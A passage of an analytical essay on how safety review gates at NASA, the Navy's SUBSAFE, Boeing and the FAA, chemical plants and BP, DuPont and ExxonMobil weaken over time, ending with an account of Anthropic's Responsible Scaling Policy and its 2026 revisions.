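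After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss was about 68 per cent even without the reforms.

A more recent case suggests that schedules still influence NASA's reviews. In June 2024 NASA let two astronauts fly the first crewed test of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and operated under contract. Several thrusters failed on the way to the space station. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts waited until March 2025 to return in a SpaceX capsule. NASA's reviewers therefore prevented the riskier crewed return, but only after approving the launch. In early 2026 the agency classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (Spaceflight Now,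 *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026).

NASA's inspector general later blamed an inflated view of the readiness of Boeing's Starliner capsule, unrealistic schedules and too little NASA oversight, as the pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) reported for the Russian technology site iXBT. According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026), no astronauts will fly in the capsule before 2028.

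### SUBSAFE

The board compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy thinks that a pipe joint burst, that salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice blocked the air system that should have lifted the submarine to the surface.

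The Navy had received a warning. Thresher had about 3,000 pipe joints of the suspect kind, and at its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. It found that 14 per cent of those were substandard. If the rest were similar, the ship had more than 400 substandard joints.

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the USS Thresher sank, and issued its certification rules that December. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for the programme's technical requirements, explained in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor, so SUBSAFE's staff can't accept a weakness in the hull because the submarine is strong elsewhere.

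Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. A worker who welds a pipe must sign a record of the work, and the Navy keeps the test results for the life of the submarine. If the record is missing, the Navy can't certify the weld, even if the weld is good.

Three separate offices take part in certifying a submarine. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. After construction or a major overhaul, auditors inspect each submarine before it goes to sea. The programme manager then presents the evidence to a senior official in front of the other two offices, and any of the three can stop the certification over an unresolved problem. After sea trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before allowing unrestricted use. Auditors also periodically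 inspect the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters.

SUBSAFE, the gate the Navy runs for its own submarines, shows that reviewers can be independent of a schedule without working for an outside regulator. NASA's safety office also signed the launch certificate, but the shuttle programme controlled the money, the engineering and the waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the Navy taught its people about past disasters, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers. Staff in the submarine programme listen each year to a recording of a hull collapsing. By 2003 the Navy's separate reactor programme had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident.

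The board thought SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure. But Sullivan told Congress that compulsory staff cuts had continued, and that he was worried about the Navy's ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance in the near future.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The average for 1915 to 1963 exaggerates the improvement, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. But even at the postwar rate of one every six years, the chance of losing no more than one submarine in the next forty years would have been about 1 per cent. Better designs and training must explain some of the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

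SUBSAFE has weakened at times. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of the programme, and the following year it set up the independent safety office. Audits found faults in certified equipment, and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made the inquiry more urgent. The reviewers found that the programme, then about 21 years old, suffered from complacency "fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy found and corrected these problems without losing a submarine, partly because it was studying another organisation's disaster.

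The audits also missed falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified them from 1985 to 2017 and pleaded guilty in 2021. A rule requiring written evidence fails if the evidence is false and nobody repeats the test. The Navy said it had taken steps to keep the affected submarines safe, and no hull is known to have failed because of the castings.

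### How the 737 MAX passed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The FAA has never had enough specialists to do all this work, so it has long delegated part of it to the manufacturers' employees.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf, and they reported to it on that work. From 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage the employees who did this. Their pay and promotion depended on Boeing, which had aircraft to deliver. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

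Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines could avoid expensive simulator training if the FAA certified the MAX as a variant. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply.

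MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recounts that Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable by itself. Many FAA specialists did not know how powerful it had become. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Congressional investigators later found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers during certification.

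On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

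These events fit poorly with the view that a disaster makes firms strict about safety. The first crash killed more people than the loss of the Thresher, and its connection to MCAS was clear within days, but neither Boeing nor the FAA grounded the aircraft until after a second crash, which brought the total to 346 deaths.

### Boeing's reforms and the door plug

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. It created one in 2019, and the company set up a central safety organisation. Boeing's engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft programme, much as the board that investigated the Columbia accident had wanted at NASA.

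In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf, made it illegal to interfere with them, and restricted the FAA's ability to delegate certification of critical new design features. It also ordered an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with delegated powers.

The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing made two other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. This may have been a fair exchange, since pilots benefit from similar cockpits across a fleet. But the requirement now covered fewer aircraft, so the exemption counts as a weakening after two years.

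On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the two seats beside the hole happened to be empty. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel the previous September to reach damaged rivets. Nobody made the required record of its removal, so later inspectors had no reason to check the bolts.

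The accident shows the limits of independent sign-off. Since late 2019, FAA inspectors, not Boeing employees, had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, including this one. But an inspector who relies on factory records can't find work that nobody recorded. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had also been unclear for at least ten years, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. So the problem probably predated the 2019 reforms, which had focused on design.

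The expert panel began its review well before the door-plug accident and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety. It also found that employees who acted for the FAA were better protected than before, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance when deciding on pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because another employee had pressed one of the employees acting for the agency to approve a MAX in time for delivery, even though that person had found that it did not meet the standards.

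After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month and put more inspectors in its factories. The limit cost Boeing a great deal of revenue, although the accident had killed nobody. The FAA began to relax its controls in September 2025, when it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. In October it allowed MAX production to rise to 42 a month, and Boeing planned to reach 47 in 2026.

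The FAA justified the change by saying that production quality had improved and that it wanted its inspectors to spend more time watching assembly. Watching assembly may catch more faults than a final signature, as the missing bolts suggest. But the change also weakened the final check, because Boeing's employees could again approve aircraft that their employer wanted to deliver.

### Independence or the size of the disaster

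| Entry | NASA after Challenger | NASA after Columbia | SUBSAFE | Boeing after the MAX crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7 deaths, January 1986, after years of damaged seals | 7 deaths, February 2003, after repeated foam strikes | 129 deaths, April 1963, after tests found bad joints | 346 deaths, October 2018 and March 2019 |
| Gate adopted | Headquarters safety office, July 1986 (internal, advisory) | Independent technical authority, late 2004 (internal; the Administrator can overrule it) | Certification by evidence, June 1963 (internal, can block) | Safety organisation, 2019 (internal); certification law, December 2020 (external, can block) |
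| First documented weakening | Fewer government inspections, 1996 | Authority moved into field centres, after summer 2005 | Requirements treated as goals, mid-1980s | Exemption from the crew-alerting rule, December 2022 |
| Cause of the weakening or survival | Budget cuts and confidence in a "mature" shuttle | New Administrator's reorganisation | Past success; audits restored it | Delays in certifying two models |

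Boeing's reforms followed the worst disasters but showed weaknesses within about four years, whereas NASA's lasted about ten and the Navy's about 21. Reviewers' independence from the schedule fits this order better than the severity of the disasters does. In the Navy, people with no responsibility for delivery dates could stop a submarine. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and Boeing's reviewers depended on Boeing for their careers.

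Three organisations are too few to settle the matter, and the Navy differs from the others. It has no competitors or shareholders, and SUBSAFE has one narrow purpose. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because NASA had no rival for the shuttle's work and still hurried. Another comparison is the Air Force, which pays the non-profit Aerospace Corporation to verify independently that its rockets are ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9 per cent of these launches failed, against 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. The Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the review.

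Safety practices eroded even at the Navy, where reviewers were independent. Their independence seems to have helped the Navy find and reverse the erosion, because the auditors looking for it did not have to deliver submarines. NASA's outside advisers also found problems in 1990, 1999 and 2002, but they could only write reports.

Objections from NASA's engineering and safety staff stopped Discovery from launching in 2009 but not in 2006. The formal structure was much the same in both years, and the outcome depended on who was in charge. Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, a similar objection would have held up a submarine until somebody resolved it.

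## Chemical plants: reviews before start-up and after every change

At a chemical plant, the nearest equivalent to a product release comes when staff first let dangerous chemicals into the equipment. Engineers then keep changing the plant by replacing pumps, rerouting pipes and trying new ingredients, and any of these changes can make a safe plant dangerous. American law therefore requires a pre-startup safety review before a new or substantially altered process starts running, and a management of change review before any change to the process.

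### What the two reviews require

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the American rule, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It covers processes that hold more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. Before the chemicals go in, the pre-startup review must confirm that:

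- the equipment matches its design;
- adequate procedures exist for operation, maintenance and emergencies;
- a team has analysed what could go wrong in a new plant and the company has dealt with its recommendations, or a modified plant has passed its management of change review;
- everyone who will operate the process has finished training.

For each change, the company must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety, how long it will last, which operating procedures need rewriting and who has to authorise it. A replacement that meets the original design specification, such as a new steel valve identical to the old one, is exempt. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* gives a switch from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change that needs checking.

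The rule does not specify who signs the authorisation. Each company writes its own procedure, and the manager who signs may also be responsible for the plant's output. California requires "knowledgeable operating employees" to take part in the pre-startup review, according to Public.Law's *California Labor Code Section 7863*, but no official has to approve the start-up. The law requires companies to run these reviews themselves, and an inspector can fine a company for skipping one, usually after the plant is already running.

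Since the 1990s, European law has also required operators of the most dangerous sites to send the authorities a safety report before start-up. The authorities must forbid start-up if the precautions are seriously deficient.

### Four accidents and three sets of rules

On 27 March 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of a row of six reactors. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary bypass pipe so that production could continue. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, records that nobody drew a plan of the bypass or pressure-tested it after installation, and that only limited calculations were done. The plant ran for two months before the bypass ruptured on Saturday 1 June, causing an explosion that killed 28 workers. On a weekday, the main office block would have been full.

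*Flixborough 50 Years On*, in The Chemical Engineer, recounts that the official inquiry blamed the explosion on a modification to the plant "which destroyed its integrity". Engineers still disagree about what made the bypass pipe fail. One theory is that water mixed with the hot liquid and caused a sudden rise in pressure. Whatever the cause, a management of change review would have required an engineer to explain why the bypass was safe before the plant restarted.

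In July 1976 a runaway reaction at a plant near Seveso, Italy, spread dioxin over about ten square miles. The European Commission's *Seveso II General Presentation and Explanation of Requirements* reports no immediate deaths, but more than 600 people had to leave their homes. The first Seveso Directive followed in 1982, after almost three years of negotiations. It required companies to identify their major hazards and report them to the authorities.

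In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people by the lowest official counts, and many more by later ones. OSHA investigated American plants that made or used the same chemical and found that none of its standards dealt specifically with large accidental releases. In August 1985 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people but killed no one. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), this accident led the agency to look beyond its existing standards.

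OSHA still took until July 1990 to propose a rule. An explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 people in October 1989 (24 by OSHA's count), and another at an Arco plant had killed 17 earlier in July 1990. In November 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to issue a rule that included both reviews, and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a separate rule to protect people living near plants. EPA's risk management rule also requires a pre-startup review, and its wording, as given in J. J. Keller's *Pre-startup review*, is nearly identical to OSHA's.

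| Rule | Adopted | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso Directive | June 1982 | 8 years from Flixborough; 5 years 11 months from Seveso |
| US process safety rule | February 1992 | 7 years 2 months from Bhopal; 2 years 4 months from Phillips |
| US risk management rule | June 1996 | 11 years 6 months from Bhopal; 6 years 7 months from Phillips |

The short lag after Phillips is misleading, because OSHA had been running special inspections of chemical plants since the accident at Institute and already had an industry group's draft to work from. As with the American drug law of 1938, a disaster sped up a reform that others had begun. The lag was much longer for the specific lesson of Flixborough, since American law did not require companies to review modifications until almost 18 years after that explosion.

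Some companies reviewed changes long before that. The American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice in 1990, and most of the industry supported OSHA's decision to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Unions thought the rule was too weak. A witness from the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers told OSHA that the rule would require companies "to do no more than" they already did. Even if that was true of careful companies, the rule still helped by requiring careless ones to follow the same practices.

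### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself. Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988, after Bhopal had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to promise to follow codes on process safety, pollution and other matters. For years they mostly assessed their own compliance, unlike nuclear operators, whose plants INPO inspected.

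Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, allowing for the size and type of each factory. Companies with worse records for their type of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

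Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

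Yet *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published by the same two economists in the same year, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. That implies a fall from about 4.3 accidents to 1.3. The reduction was even larger for accidents involving breaches of the programme's codes.

These findings can all be true, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A company therefore has a financial reason to follow a code on explosions even if nobody checks, but much less reason to follow one on emissions. An accident at one member's plant also damages the others' reputations, which gives them a reason to share what they know about preventing accidents.

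Measurement may explain part of the difference. Companies report their own emissions, so a member that starts measuring more carefully can appear to pollute more. Serious accidents are harder to overlook, but they are rare, so a modest number of unreported ones could change the estimate. The accident study also ran until 2010, so it covers years when both American safety rules were in force. Those rules applied to members and non-members alike, but members may have been better prepared to comply.

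In the 2000s the trade association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' safety and environmental management. The pollution study ends before this change. The accident study covers years before and after it, so its overall average does not show how much certification added.

There is mildly encouraging evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) found that certified American factories cut their toxic emissions more than other factories did. But the certified factories had chosen to seek certification, and statistical adjustments may not remove all the differences between them and the rest. Auditors of this kind also check whether a company has a proper system for managing risks, not whether a particular plant is safe to start.

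### BP

On 23 March 2005, BP was restarting a unit at its Texas City refinery after maintenance. Operators overfilled a tower, flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's policy required a pre-startup safety review, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that nobody had carried one out. The people who died were working in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. BP had also let contractors use one of these trailers before finishing the management of change review for it.

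BP had plenty of warning. The board counted eight serious releases from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. BP had also cut the refinery's budget, and managers took comfort from a low rate of ordinary injuries. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had mistakenly relied on injury rates to judge safety at all five of its American refineries. Falls and cuts are common enough to measure from year to year, but a refinery can reduce them without becoming any less likely to explode.

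BP accepted the panel's recommendations, appointed an independent monitor and introduced a new management system throughout the company. But in October 2009 OSHA proposed fining it $87 million, mostly for failing to correct hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to correct after the explosion. BP disputed the charges and later paid $50.6 million to settle part of the case.

On 20 April 2010, just over three years after the Baker report, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. In the days before the explosion, BP's engineers had repeatedly changed their plan for closing the well. The presidential commission on the spill found no evidence that these changes had gone through a formal risk assessment or a review by the company's experts.

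BP seems to have treated Texas City as a lesson about refineries, although reviewing changes mattered equally for wells. The Baker panel had examined only refineries, and the American process safety rule exempts oil and gas drilling. The oil spill therefore does not show that the refinery reforms had lost their effect. After the spill, BP created a central safety division with authority to intervene in any of its operations.

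### DuPont

DuPont began as a gunpowder maker in 1802. One of its early rules, usually dated to 1811, barred employees from a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had personally operated it. This was a pre-startup review in which the manager risked being killed if the mill was unsafe. Gunpowder mills had been exploding for centuries, so the founder needed no new disaster to see the danger. DuPont later became so well known for safety that it sold safety training to other companies.

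In January 2010 a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, died after a worn hose sprayed him with phosgene, a poisonous gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that in 1988 DuPont had considered enclosing the phosgene equipment, at a cost of about $2 million, and decided against it. In November 2010 an explosion at a DuPont plant near Buffalo, New York, killed a contractor.

In November 2014, four workers died at La Porte, Texas, when nearly 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, escaped inside a building whose ventilation fans were not working. Staff had been trying to restart the unit after a pipe became blocked. They warmed the pipe and opened valves into a vent line without a formal review of where the chemical might go. Workers had grown used to draining liquid from that line inside the building, which fits Vaughan's account of normalised deviance.

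The CSB noted that DuPont surveyed its staff mainly about preventing personal injuries. DuPont and BP had therefore relied on similar figures. A company can be very good at enforcing habits such as holding the handrail and still not notice that its reviews of dangerous equipment have weakened.

### ExxonMobil

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. In 1992 Exxon introduced the Operations Integrity Management System, which required reviews before start-up and for every significant change. People often cite the system as proof that a company can stay cautious after a disaster.

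The best evidence for this is the Blackbeard well. In 2006, 17 years after the *Valdez*, ExxonMobil's drilling staff worried about extreme pressures more than 30,000 feet below the Gulf of Mexico. The company gave up a valuable project, abandoning the well short of its target after spending well over $100 million. Another company, McMoRan, reopened the well in 2008 and drilled deeper without a blowout. As with Discovery's delay in 2009, nobody can say whether stopping prevented an accident.

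But the system had already failed in September 1998, when an explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which belonged to an Exxon subsidiary, killed two workers and cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria. A royal commission found that the company had planned a detailed hazard study of the plant for 1995 but never carried it out. The company had also moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne without properly assessing how this would affect safety. An internal review only months before the explosion had found that the management system was working well.

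In 2015, an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of equipment close to tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. No acid escaped from the tanks. Staff had reused a 2012 exception to the normal procedure without checking that it suited the new conditions. The refinery and the well both belonged to ExxonMobil and came under the same written system, so the quality of that system cannot explain why the review worked at the well and failed at the refinery.

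| Entry | BP | DuPont | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 15 deaths, March 2005, after eight releases from 1994 | Known danger of gunpowder | *Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 |
| Gate adopted | New management system after the Baker report of January 2007 (internal) | Manager runs a new mill first, about 1811 (internal, can block) | Operations Integrity Management System, 1992 (internal, can block) |
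| First documented weakening | Unreviewed changes to the well plan, April 2010 | Unclear; serious failures by January 2010 | Hazard study planned for 1995 and not done |
| Cause of the weakening or survival | Lessons from refineries not applied to drilling | Attention to personal injuries; growing used to faults | Weak local practice; strong support from senior managers at Blackbeard |

The lifespans are about three years for both BP and ExxonMobil. DuPont's cannot be calculated because other reviews had long since replaced the early rule. All three companies are also so large that a determined investigator will probably find a weak plant somewhere. A fairer measure would be the share of each company's start-ups and changes that went through a proper review, but companies do not publish it.

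### Regulators that changed their minds

The two American reviews have lasted longer than any of these companies' reforms. Both were still in OSHA's rule in August 2026, more than 34 years after the agency adopted it. Debate about the reviews has been over what to add to them.

In April 2013 a fertiliser warehouse exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and in January 2017 EPA tightened its risk management rule. The changes included requiring outside audits after an accident and making some plants consider safer technology. An industry coalition petitioned against the changes the following month. EPA delayed them, a court ruled against the delay in August 2018, and in December 2019 the agency repealed several of the main provisions. EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* states that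 most of the key 2017 provisions never took effect. EPA tightened the rule again in March 2024.

On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to loosen its Risk Management Program rule once more. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) counts 14 substantive issues in the proposal, and in August it expected a final rule by the end of the year. On 24 September the campaign group Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. The 2024 requirements had therefore not yet been repealed, but companies had little reason to spend money on any they could put off.

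EPA expects the proposal to save companies about $235–242 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The agency wants to drop requirements if no specific data show that they reduce accidents. That test is hard for such rules to meet. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 accidents reported by plants covered by the rule since 2004, with 113 deaths. That is roughly 130 accidents a year among nearly 12,000 plants. If a requirement applies to only a few plants and keeps changing before it takes effect, nobody can collect the data that would justify keeping it. These figures also don't show that the stricter version works.

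Party control of the White House explains the timing of these reversals better than fading memory does. The 2019 repeal came less than seven years after the West explosion, and the 2026 proposal followed a change of president, not a long period without accidents. European rules have been steadier. After Bhopal and a polluting warehouse fire in Switzerland, the European Union strengthened the Seveso rules in 1996 and revised them again in 2012. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) finds that plants now operate more safely, though the Commission is assessing its own law.

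The CSB's survival has been similarly uncertain. It cannot shut down a plant or fine a company, but most of what outsiders know about Texas City, La Porte and Torrance comes from its investigations. President Trump has proposed eliminating it in five budget requests, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress refused each time, and it gave the board $14 million for the year ending in September 2026.

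In May 2026 a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reported that the board might run out of money before it finished investigating. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary* shows that even after the deaths, the House's 2027 spending bill offered the board only $8 million. The board was still operating in November, when it released a safety video. If it closed, companies would still have to do both reviews, but the public would be much less likely to learn when they had skipped one.

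## AI companies' written commitments before any catastrophe

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. The company withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy by then.

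OpenAI once held back a model for nine months, though it had not harmed anyone. But the company did not yet sell access to its models, so the delay cost it little, and it had no written rule about which models to withhold or for how long. Anthropic wrote such a rule in 2023, when it had paying customers and several rivals.

### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. The safeguards had to prevent customers from misusing the model and thieves from stealing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

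Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to its models at the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models at those levels would need.

Under the policy's pause commitment, Anthropic would stop training or releasing the model if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

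*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also describes the policy's escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act.

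### What the policy did before 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established that it could. The FDA likewise withheld approval of thalidomide because it lacked evidence that the drug was safe. The most important safeguards were classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them and reports that the cost was reasonable.

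OpenAI adopted a similar framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so after eight. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had such frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 had persuaded 16 AI companies to promise them.

The policy therefore changed what Anthropic released but never forced the company to stop. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready when Anthropic needed them, so the release of Opus 4 did not show whether the company would have held the model back if they had not been ready.

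Anthropic had also been loosening the policy since its first year. In October 2024 it reported several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

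In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May, about a week before it released Opus 4, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to trick the classifiers than to steal a model. Both changes had plausible explanations, but both made the policy easier to satisfy. This is the sequence we would expect from Dekker's account of drift, in which one small adaptation makes the next easier to justify.

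### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, 29 months after the policy first took effect, Anthropic rewrote it and dropped the pause commitment.

One reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

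This ambiguity weakened Anthropic's case to outsiders. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. But American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety was slow.

Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a research institute, defines five security levels for model weights. The highest is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

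Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents this as a collective action problem. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had been tested, acknowledging that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel for staff to report breaches. But it stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, and it turned its promise of stronger security against theft by foreign states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

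Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding, some of which it has met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished a system for attacking its own classifiers to find weaknesses.

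In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to hurry.

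### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. On 2 April it stated explicitly that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Later that month it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

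Other revisions altered the thresholds. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. But the weapon need only threaten as much harm as COVID-19 did, whereas before it had to threaten far more. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is stricter overall.

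The threshold for automated research changed twice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company reaches it if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, or if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, for example, the faster year must bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision also made the threshold harder to reach by excluding cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

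In another July change, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a redacted version. Anthropic said its growth had made wider sharing too risky. That may be true, but staff who can read the whole report are among the few people able to challenge it.

### GovAI's assessment and Mowshowitz's criticism

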